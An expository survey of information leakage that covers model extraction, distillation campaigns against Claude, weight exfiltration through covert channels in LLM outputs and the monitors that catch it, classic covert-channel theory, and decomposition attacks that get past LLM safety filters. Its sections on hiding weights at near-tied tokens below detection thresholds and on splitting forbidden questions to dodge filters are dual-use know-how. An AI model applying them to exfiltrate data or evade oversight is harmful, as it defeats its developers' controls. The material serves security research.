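Researchers have also tried to recover exact parameters from neural networks that return only labels. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which the output rises in a straight line. In these networks, the border between two labels consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each crease occurs where a neuron switches on or off, so an attacker who locates enough creases can work out the neurons' parameters.

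*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, which theorists usually treat as the mark of a practical attack. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that even one neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack, because it leaves almost no creases. An attacker could search for an input that switches the neuron off, but this becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose a different technique, cross-layer extraction, to get around the problem.

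The attacks have also become much faster. The 2024 method spent most of its computing time sorting crease points by the neuron that caused them. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaced that step and sped up extraction by several orders of magnitude. The tests included LeNet-5, a 1990s digit-recognition network that is tiny by current standards.

None of these attacks comes close to copying a modern language model. Carlini and colleagues point out that they require tiny changes to the input, which are impossible when the input is text, and that they can't handle components such as attention. A small monitor that reads numerical features would be a much more plausible target.

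### Training on the answers

Most people who want a copy of a model need only a model that does the same tasks about as well, not its exact parameters. They can get one by collecting the original's answers and training a new model on them, which is called *distillation*. The original is called the teacher and the copy is called the student. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

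*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) tested unauthorized distillation on embedding models, which convert text into a list of numbers so that search engines can find texts with similar meanings. The researchers bought answers from OpenAI's and Cohere's commercial models and used them to train copies that started from BERT, a freely available language model. The copies imitated the commercial models accurately and at low cost. The researchers also trained a single copy on answers from both companies. In such a case, neither company can see all of the copy's training data.

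### The campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's requests included grading answers against a rubric, so Claude acted as a reward model for DeepSeek's training.

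In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much higher figure for a later period and included more companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
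|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The periods for Alibaba overlap, so the two totals can't simply be added. The campaign may have grown after June, or Anthropic may have traced more of it.

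DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations against them. Chen and Zhang (2026) got no reply from Alibaba for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" for Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused SenseTime as well in September.

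Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and uses them to argue for export controls on chips. Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since made similar accusations. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), names six companies and says they also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory contains careless errors. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but that model came out in September 2025.

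The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the student models improved. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no measurements. There is much better evidence on how the traffic reached Claude.

### Why a limit per account fails

If each account can send q queries a day, someone with m accounts can send m × q, so lowering the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up the same rate, and Anthropic had already found a single reseller running over 20,000 at once. The cap would also have blocked many honest programmers, whose agents can make hundreds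 of requests in an afternoon.

Such a cap would hardly have affected other campaigns. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly over its 5,380 accounts, that is fewer than six requests per account per day.

Bans have the same weakness as limits. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were using the same resellers. Resellers mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Most of an account's history is therefore ordinary use, which may make the whole account look ordinary.

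Checking identities makes accounts more expensive, and Anthropic now does this when it suspects abuse. But some of the data came from real people asking their own questions. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to harvest customers' exchanges. In these cases, the combined transcripts would make a training set even if every user had a verified identity and stayed far below any reasonable limit.

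All these cases break the assumption that one account's transcript contains everything one party learns. A bound on leakage to a single account doesn't apply to someone who holds 5,000 transcripts. The Ladder leaderboard had the same problem when participants opened extra accounts, and browsers' separate privacy budgets had it when websites reacted to each other's results. A limit on the total across all customers would be sound in principle, but Anthropic can't set it below what its honest customers want to buy, and that demand is large enough to hide a campaign.

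So the company also tries to make each answer less useful to a student model. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing the full text, which distillers want most. One lab responded by sending over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning. Claude resisted the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked, so a low success rate per request gave only limited protection.

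The government advisory recommends that companies compare activity across AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because distillers deliberately spread their requests among them. It also suggests subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make the answers they collect less useful, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

### Stealing the weights themselves

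An intruder who gets into the company's servers can try to steal the model's parameters, usually called its *weights*. A successful thief gets the exact model without having to train one. But the file is enormous, and it has to leave through network connections that the company controls.

The minimum time for a theft is the size of the secret divided by the rate at which data can leave. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. If the secure network lets out no more than one megabit per second, the transfer takes

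8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds,

or about 93 days. Security staff have three months to notice the intruder, and any part of the transfer they prevent is a part of the model that the thief doesn't have.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard called ASL-3. It said it expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had otherwise taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. The accompanying report lists the limits among Anthropic's protections against attackers other than governments.

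The limit has to apply to the network as a whole. If 10,000 servers can each send one megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can send out the terabyte in about 13 minutes. This is the multiplication problem again, but it is much easier for the company to solve here. It owns the servers and can force all their traffic through one exit, whereas it can't tell how many of its customers are the same person.

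The harder problem is that a server answering customers has to send out a lot of data. A service that produces a terabyte of text a day needs an average of about 93 megabits per second to send it. A lower limit on outbound traffic would cut off customers, but at that rate a terabyte of weights could also leave in a day. If a thief replaced every answer with raw weights, customers would complain immediately. The more serious threat is a thief who uses the answers as a covert channel, hiding the weights inside text that looks normal.

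### Checking answers for hidden data

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found a way to make this channel much smaller. A language model generates each token partly at random, so a thief who controls those choices can hide data in them. For example, where two words would fit equally well, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1. The randomness comes from a number called the *seed*, so if the company records the seed for every answer, a second, trusted server can later repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same tokens.

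Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process all the tokens in parallel. The server also needs to check only a random sample of answers, provided the thief can't predict which ones.

Honest servers don't always reproduce each other's outputs exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is chosen. The trusted server therefore has to accept small deviations, and a thief can hide data in them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token with the recorded seed, and flag tokens that are too unlikely. The thief can still choose among the answers that pass, so each answer can carry at most as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the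 number of passing answers.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The minimum time to steal a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of traffic a day rises from about one day to more than 200. The result assumes that the trusted server and the logs are secure and that the thief has no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of the answers. It also doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behavior, because the trusted server would reproduce the same text.

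An attacker can spread stolen data across so many answers that no single one looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) address this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* by adding up weak evidence over many answers. But a monitor that runs indefinitely has endless chances to raise a false alarm.

Their solution works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, which grows after each answer that contains a suspicious deviation and shrinks a little after each one that doesn't. The researchers measure how often honest servers deviate and set the odds so that, against an honest server, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake reaching 200 is then at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Errors in measuring the honest rate add at most another 0.5%, so the total chance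 of a false alarm is at most 1%. This bound holds only while the customers' prompts and the server software stay similar to those used for the measurement.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open models. Against a thief who didn't know the seed, it raised the alarm in every trial, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can see where two tokens are nearly tied and deviate only there. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such a thief every time at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. At 0.010 bits per token, it caught the thief within 250 answers only 5.6% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest servers disagree more often, it never caught such a thief at any rate tested, up to 0.030 bits per token. The monitor raised no false alarms on any of the four models.

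At four bytes per token, a terabyte of text a day is about 250 billion tokens. A thief hiding 0.030 bits in each token would get out just under a gigabyte a day and need nearly three years to steal a terabyte of weights, by which time the model would be badly out of date. This estimate assumes one way of hiding data, and a better method might be faster. Rinberg and colleagues' figure of 200 days is lower because it is based on the most any thief could hide under their assumptions.

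### Small secrets and ordinary answers

These defenses work because the weights are large. Many other secrets on the same servers are tiny, such as the 128-bit keys that protect encrypted files. At one megabit per second, such a key leaks in 128 microseconds. To stretch that to 93 days, the company would have to limit the connection to one bit every 17 hours.

Checking the answers doesn't help much either. At the rate that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide the key in about 4,200 tokens. Answers in that experiment averaged roughly 280 tokens, so 15 answers would be enough. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that rates too slow to steal weights can still leak small secrets. Cutting a channel to 0.5% of its capacity makes every theft take 200 times as long, but a theft that took a fraction of a second would still take less than a minute. A company that wants to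 protect a key has to keep it off any server that an intruder could use to send answers.

A bandwidth limit does not prevent distillation, because the text a distiller collects is what the company sells, and any connection fast enough for honest customers is fast enough for a distiller posing as thousands of them. If the answers in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to about 600 gigabytes of text. A one-megabit-per-second connection could have carried that in 56 days, well within the three months over which Anthropic counted the exchanges, and a limit that served real customers would be far higher. A trusted server that rechecked the answers would find nothing wrong, since a distiller wants the same tokens that an honest server produces.

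## Covert channels in secure computer systems

Computer security researchers measured slow leaks of small secrets decades before stolen model weights became a concern. Much of their work concerned military computers that hold secret and less secret data together. They found that limiting the rate of leakage often fails to protect a short secret, and that a leaking program can do much more if it sees the system's responses before it acts.

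### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's author. Suppose a company runs a stranger's program to calculate its payroll taxes. If the program gets the taxes wrong, the company can demand compensation, using the wrong figures as evidence, but it will probably never find out if the program secretly sends the salaries to the author.

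Some routes are easy to close, such as the program writing the salaries to a file that its author can read. Others are part of the service. The program's author has to see the customer's bill, for example, and the amount can encode data. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could limit this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

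A program can also leak data through files it never writes to. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The payroll program can hold a harmless file open to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, and an accomplice can read the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files, used as clocks, synchronize the two sides so that they can send a message of any length. The payroll program can even signal by varying how busy it keeps the computer, which changes how fast other people's programs run. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect isn't zero.

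Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. This is impractical, because even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry a signal. He also proposes letting the customer decide in advance everything that outsiders could observe, including the bill and the load on the computer. The operating system then has to make the program match those choices, by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk requests. This could use a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage he mentions the less demanding option of limiting each covert channel's *capacity*, the most information it can carry per use or per second.

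### How fast a leak the US government accepted

In December 1985, the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria as its standard for computers that handle classified data. Researchers usually call a user or program with access to the secret data High and one without it Low. Information may flow from Low to High but not from High to Low. The main worry is a Trojan horse, a malicious program that runs with High's access and signals to Low.

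The standard's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* distinguishes storage channels, such as the file lock, from timing channels, such as the load on the computer. Its limits on channel speed apply to both.

| Maximum rate | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that anyone calls secure |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Eliminate or slow down where possible |
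| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but the system should be able to record its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Ignore |

The figure of 100 was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. The lower limits have weaker support. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) states that no specific policy justifies them. The main argument for accepting any leak was that many slow channels are built deep into a system's design, and closing them would make the computer worse for honest users.

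How much performance a system loses by limiting a covert channel depends on the channel. Many operating systems number new processes in order, so Low can start two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive. If they aren't, another process started in between, which may be a signal from High. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second, but assigning the numbers at random makes it negligible with almost no loss of performance. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a shared disk channel in which High fills the last free space to send a 1 and Low checks by asking for space. The system can slow this channel by delaying only the reply that the disk is full, which has little effect on honest users because they rarely see that reply.

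Timing channels are harder to limit. One method, which blurs the relationship between real time and the time programs can observe, slowed a VAX computer by 5% to 6%. Decoy processes that disturb the channel at random can remove up to about 75% of its capacity, but they take computing time from legitimate programs.

Recording the use of a channel gives limited protection. High can encrypt a message before sending it, so auditors generally can't tell what leaked, or even whether a pattern was a message or noise. The standard also required only that a system be able to keep such records, not that anyone turn recording on.

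The acceptable rate for a covert channel depends on how large the secret is and how long it stays useful, as two examples from the National Computer Security Center show. One system processes 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably catch anyone who used it for long. The Center therefore considered even that rate acceptable. Another system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of just 0.1 bits per second, at the bottom of the official scale, could leak such a key in under 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking the key would take almost nine hours, longer than the session itself.

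The limits also apply to each channel separately, so they don't cap the total across channels. The Center warned that senders can combine some channels.

### When a short message is enough

In *Covert Channels* (1994), Moskowitz and Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory argue that capacity is the wrong measure for short secrets, however low officials set the limit on it. Their main example is a channel that has zero capacity but sends messages without error.

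The channel carries one bit per use, without errors, but each use takes twice as long as the one before. If the first bit takes one second, the second takes two and the third takes four. After n uses, the sender has sent n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 seconds, an average rate of

n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per second.

Capacity is the limit of this rate as n grows, which is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive after 15 seconds. A four-digit PIN needs 14 bits, so it takes about four and a half hours. Zero capacity does reflect how slowly the channel sends longer messages, since 30 bits would take 34 years. But another of their channels also has zero capacity, and it sends 100 bits perfectly in its first second and only noise afterwards, so it may leak the whole secret in that second.

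Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, designed capacity to describe long messages over long periods. For short ones, Moskowitz and Kang propose a *small message criterion*, which specifies how much leakage a system's owner will tolerate in terms of three quantities:

- the length of the message in bits;
- the time it takes to send;
- its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives.

Slightly reducing the fidelity of a leak does little to protect a key. If a thief receives a 64-bit key with at most four wrong bits, a computer can try all of the roughly 680,000 possible corrections almost instantly. To protect the key, its owner would have to set the tolerated fidelity very low.

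Moskowitz and Kang don't suggest values for the three quantities, and they left the trade-off between the criterion and performance to later work. They meant the criterion to supplement capacity, which is still the better guide to the theft of a very large file. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise and systems where the harm depends on a sustained rate of leakage.

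### A sender who sees the random bit first

Randomness can hide a secret completely from someone who watches the system and still let a Trojan horse send messages through it. The security researchers Wittbold and Johnson devised a short program that does this, and O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, use it to explain what a better definition of security needs. The program repeats three steps:

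1. It picks a random bit and shows it to High.
2. High enters a bit.
3. It shows Low the exclusive-or of the two bits.

Low never sees the random bit. If Low sees a 1, High's bit and the random bit differ, so High may have entered a 1 when the random bit was 0, or a 0 when it was 1. If the random bit is a fair coin flip and High chooses without seeing it, Low learns nothing about High's bit.

But High does see it. To send a 1, High enters the opposite of the random bit, and to send a 0, High enters the same bit. Low then receives High's message perfectly in every round. In symbols, if x is the random bit and z is the message, High enters x ⊕ z and Low sees

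x ⊕ (x ⊕ z) = z.

Low still can't tell what High *entered*. With a fair random bit, High's entry is independent of what Low sees, so the mutual information between them and the min-entropy leakage are both zero. Any test that measures only how much Low learns about High's inputs would pass this program, although it transmits one full bit per round.

Such a test is flawed because the secret is z, which High never enters. Wittbold and Johnson instead protected High's *strategy*, the rule that determines High's next input from everything High has seen so far. Their condition, *nondeducibility on strategies*, requires that anything Low might see be possible under every strategy High could follow. The program fails this condition because if High's strategy is to send a 1 in every round, Low can never see a 0, so a Low user who sees a 0 can rule that strategy out.

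This condition concerns only what is possible, so it can miss a leak that changes probabilities. Suppose a program passes each of High's bits to Low but flips 1% of them at random. Low can see any sequence whatever strategy High uses, yet Low receives about 0.92 bits per round. For programs with known probabilities, O'Neill and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which High's strategy may not change the probability of anything Low sees. They also treat all low-level users as one person who knows everything any of them has seen. This avoids the mistake of checking each account separately when one attacker may hold thousands.

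### Separating leakage from feedback

The usual measures can also overstate leakage, because feedback can make a system appear to leak when it transmits nothing. In the online shop that offers a cheap or an expensive product, the public offer influences who the secret buyer is, which accounts for part of the correlation between them. Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, in *Information Flow in Interactive Systems*, replace the simple table of probabilities with a channel in which each output can depend on all the earlier inputs and outputs (memory), and so can each secret input (feedback).

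Suppose a machine flips a fair coin every day and announces the result, regardless of what anyone does. An employee secretly takes the train to work the day after heads and the bus the day after tails. Over 100 days, the mutual information between the employee's choices and the coin flips is 99 bits, because every choice except the first is determined by the previous day's flip. But the machine reveals nothing about the employee, since it would produce the same flips if the employee walked.

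*Directed information* counts only what flows from the secret inputs to the outputs. If A₁, A₂, … are the inputs and B₁, B₂, … are the outputs over T steps, it is

I(Aᵀ → Bᵀ) = Σₜ I(Aᵗ ; Bₜ | Bᵗ⁻¹),

where t runs from 1 to T, Aᵗ stands for the first t inputs and Bᵗ⁻¹ for the outputs before step t. Each term measures what the new output reveals about the inputs *so far*, given the earlier outputs. Ordinary mutual information is the same sum with all T inputs in every term, including inputs that come after the output. If an output is correlated with a choice that nobody has made yet, feedback must be the reason. For the coin machine, every term in the directed sum is zero. The 99 bits all belong to the flow in the other direction, from outputs to inputs, and the two flows always add up to the mutual information.

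Alvim and colleagues' main example is an anonymous auction, which can have both feedback and leakage. Feedback occurs when the seller announces each price increase, which affects who bids next. Leakage occurs if a corrupt seller knows who made the last bid and chooses the next increase to help a friend, because the public prices then carry information about the secret bidders.

The employee might reasonably object that something has leaked, because anyone who knows the habit and hears the coin flips knows how the employee got to work on 99 of the 100 days. Alvim and colleagues answer that knowledge of how people react to the outputs is background knowledge, which the observer had before the system ran. This resembles the argument over the census, where a neighbor's record may allow a good guess about someone who never filled in the form. Directed information is the right measure for a designer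 who wants to know what the system transmits, but it is much less useful for finding out what an observer can infer.

To solve Wittbold and Johnson's puzzle, directed information also has to be measured from High's strategy or message, not from the bits High enters. Those bits are independent of everything Low sees, so the directed information from them is zero too. Alvim and colleagues similarly represent the secret user by "reaction functions", which map the outputs so far to the next input.

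Mestel sees little practical value in measuring leakage with either kind of information, because both are averages. He keeps the strategies in his own theory but measures min-entropy leakage instead.

### Logarithmic or linear growth

Mestel studies systems in which High and Low each send an input and receive an output at every step. Each system has a finite number of internal states and makes no random choices. Its leakage after n steps is then the logarithm of the number of different transcripts that Low could see, depending on what High does, when Low uses the strategy that reveals the most.

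Mestel proves that this number always grows either exponentially, which makes the leakage linear, or like n^k for some whole number k, which makes the leakage grow like k·log n. If k is zero, the total leakage stays within a fixed limit however long the system runs.

The gap arises roughly because a system with finitely many states has to keep returning to the same ones. Suppose High can bring the system back to some state in two ways that look different to Low. High can then choose between them repeatedly, sending another bit each time. If no state allows this, High can only decide when to move from one repeating pattern to the next, and can never go back. With a limited number of such decisions and about n possible times for each, the number of combinations grows as a power of n.

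One of Mestel's examples is a scheduler that shares a resource, such as a printer, between High and Low. Low starts with priority. High can take over at any time and keep the resource while using it continuously. Once High stops, priority returns to Low permanently.

Low learns the most by asking for the printer at every step. The replies are a run of yeses, then possibly a run of noes while High is printing, then yeses until the end. High controls only when the noes start and stop, which allows about n²/2 different transcripts. The leakage therefore grows like 2·log n, reaching about 19 bits after a thousand steps and about 39 after a million. A system that passed High's messages on to Low would leak a million bits in a million steps.

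A small change to the rules would greatly increase the leakage. If High could interrupt as often as it liked, it could send a new bit at almost every step, and leakage would grow linearly. If High could interrupt at most ten times, growth would stay logarithmic, but a thousand steps could leak about 138 bits. Ten interruptions have twenty start and stop times, which determine the whole transcript. A thousand Claude Code verdicts with up to twenty denials have the same ceiling, for much the same reason.

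The proof comes with an algorithm that determines which case a given system belongs to and, in the logarithmic case, finds k. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the system's description. A designer could therefore check a small protocol before anyone uses it, without having to think of every possible attack. When Mestel published the result, nobody had yet built convenient software for running this check.

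Mestel calls logarithmic growth safe because it barely helps an attacker who has to guess a long key. After a million steps of the scheduler, a 128-bit key would still have about 2⁸⁹ candidates. He accepts that the label doesn't fit every situation. Nineteen bits are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, and by the small message criterion the scheduler would not protect one. The test also ignores speed, so a leak of one bit per century counts as linear and therefore dangerous. Mestel gives a way to calculate the exact leakage for a fixed number of steps, but it can require a much larger description of the system, and he leaves open whether an efficient method exists.

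The theorem also leaves out many systems that matter in practice:

- **Random choices.** Mestel leaves probabilistic systems as an open problem. Counting transcripts no longer gives the leakage, because High can make some of them more likely without making any impossible.
- **Several users.** If innocent users also affect what Low sees, the growth rate is an open problem too. Mestel expects the same gap between the two cases but doesn't prove it.
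- **Unpredictable behavior without known probabilities.** The theorem holds if the designer assumes the worst, which is that High controls every unpredictable choice. It is open if those choices are independent of High's secret.

A trained monitor running on a computer is a finite-state system, but it has too many states for an algorithm that needs a list of them to be practical. The theorem is much better suited to the simple rules around a monitor, such as one that ends a session after a set number of denials.

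### The Pump

The Naval Research Laboratory also built a device to limit a leak that designers can't simply remove. High systems often need data from Low ones, and Low systems need confirmation that their messages have arrived. Every acknowledgement is a signal from High to Low, so a High system can send information by varying the timing of its replies.

Moskowitz and Kang explain why dropping the acknowledgements doesn't work. In a payroll database, employees' hours are Low data and their pay is High data. Each week, a Low program sends the High system a request to calculate the pay, then resets the hours to zero. Without an acknowledgement, the Low program may reset the hours before High has read them. The database could keep old versions of the record, but storage is limited, so it has to delete them eventually. If High is slow or the request gets lost, the correct hours may be deleted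 before High reads them.

Adding noise to the replies can be just as damaging. Moskowitz and Kang analyze a database in which every update by Low needs the approval of 14 other users, one of whom is High. A single rejection blocks the update. High can send a 1 by rejecting it and a 0 by approving it, although another user's rejection will sometimes turn a 0 into a 1. The system could disrupt the signal by making every user's vote a rejection with probability p. The table applies their formulas to a system that holds one vote per second. The last column assumes that High sends at the channel's full capacity.

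| Chance of rejection per user | Capacity, bits per second | Average wait for an honest update | Time to leak a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 second | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 0.15 | 5 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 20% | 0.030 | 28 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 30% | 0.005 | 3.5 minutes | 7 hours |

A 30% chance of rejection slows the leak by a factor of about 190, but it also makes an honest update take about 210 times as long.

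*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) introduced the Pump, which sits between the Low and High systems and separates High's replies from the ones Low receives. When Low sends a message, the Pump stores it in a buffer and sends Low an acknowledgement itself. It delivers the message to High separately and deletes its copy only after High confirms receipt, so messages aren't lost when High is slow or busy.

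If the Pump acknowledged every message immediately, a fast Low system could fill the buffer. Low would then have to wait until High made room, and High could signal to Low by varying when it did so. The Pump therefore matches Low's pace to High's. It keeps a moving average of High's recent reply times and delays each acknowledgement to Low by a random time that depends on this average.

Some information still gets through, because the average depends on High's behavior. A fixed delay would leak nothing until the buffer filled, but it would slow Low down unnecessarily whenever High was fast and fill the buffer whenever High was slow. Moskowitz and Kang say the Pump doesn't reduce performance when the two systems normally respond at about the same speed. They also say it makes even the shortest message very hard to send quickly, as their small message criterion requires.

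Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005), in *The Pump*, report difficulties with manufacturing the device and getting it certified. Kadloor, Kiyavash and colleagues (2012), a group that included both inventors, later modeled the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback. They derived an upper limit on the capacity of its covert channel in terms of directed information.

A simplified pump shows how such a limit works. Suppose High's average reply time can vary from one to three seconds, and the pump adds a random delay of up to one second, with every value equally likely. An acknowledgement can arrive anywhere in a three-second range, and the noise alone accounts for one second of that range. The ratio of the two ranges limits each acknowledgement to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, even if High sees the timing of all the earlier ones. Without the noise, and with a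 clock accurate to a millisecond, High could choose among about 2,000 delays and send about 11 bits per acknowledgement.

More noise lowers the limit further but also delays legitimate messages more. An extra delay of up to ten seconds would reduce the limit to about 0.26 bits per acknowledgement, but it would delay the average message by five seconds instead of half a second.

The moving average slows the leak without adding delay. If it covers the last 30 replies, High has to keep up a new speed for 30 messages to move the average from one second to three. Low can then read one bit without error, because with up to one second of noise the two ranges of arrival times don't overlap. At that pace, each bit takes a little over a minute on average, and a 128-bit key takes under three hours. A longer average would slow the leak further, but the pump would also take longer to adjust when High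 really became busier, and its buffer would be more likely to fill up.

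## Language-model filters and harmless answers that add up

A chatbot can reveal what its developers want to withhold even if nobody has planted a Trojan horse program in it, because dangerous knowledge consists largely of ordinary facts with innocent uses. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters, which are separate models that check requests and replies. The model and its filters usually assess one exchange at a time, so someone who collects enough acceptable answers may be able to work out an answer the model would have refused to give.

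### Forcing a forbidden answer, or inferring it

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, usually with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get past the model's safety training. An *inferential adversary* wants to learn the forbidden information, whether or not any reply contains it.

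Suppose a bank's chatbot must not reveal which of 4,000 companies a client plans to buy. It refuses to name the company, but it tells an employee that the company makes medical devices, which leaves 200 candidates. Further replies reveal that the company is Danish, which leaves ten, and that it has about 300 staff, which leaves one. No reply contains the name, so a filter that looks for the name finds nothing, and a test that counts forbidden outputs gives the chatbot a perfect score.

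Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure what the adversary believes before and after the exchange. If p₀ is the probability that the adversary gave to the correct forbidden answer at the start, and p₁ is the probability afterwards, the *impermissible information leakage* is

p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

With logarithms to base 2, a move from 10% to 90% scores 2.85 bits. A move from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the factor p₁ reduces its score to 0.03 bits because the adversary still thinks the correct answer is almost certainly wrong. The measure also differs from mutual information in counting only belief in the correct answer. If the bank employee becomes certain of the wrong company, mutual information records a large leak, whereas this measure records none.

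The leakage measure gives little weight to drops in the adversary's belief in the correct answer, though. Suppose an attack moves that belief from 50% to 99% half of the time, and from 50% to 1% the other half. The average belief stays at 50%, but the average leakage is 0.46 bits, because each success scores 0.98 and each failure only −0.06.

### Six questions to a filtered model

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, an earlier version of the same paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter classified as unsafe. The adversary, a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could send six queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with filters on its inputs and outputs.

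In a *decomposition attack*, the small model split the forbidden question into smaller ones, asked three of them, read the replies, asked three more and chose an answer. The comparison method was PAIR, an established jailbreak in which a model keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the replies. The table gives the average leakage, with its standard error, and the average number of filter flags per attack.

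| Attack | Adversary | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Decomposition extracted more in all four comparisons and raised fewer flags. The differences in leakage are statistically significant except for Mistral on chemistry, where the p-value is 0.32. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, which makes the scores harder to interpret. An adversary that starts with 25% on each of four options and gains 0.95 ends up about 67% sure of the correct answer if the base is 2, and about 81% sure if the logarithm is natural.

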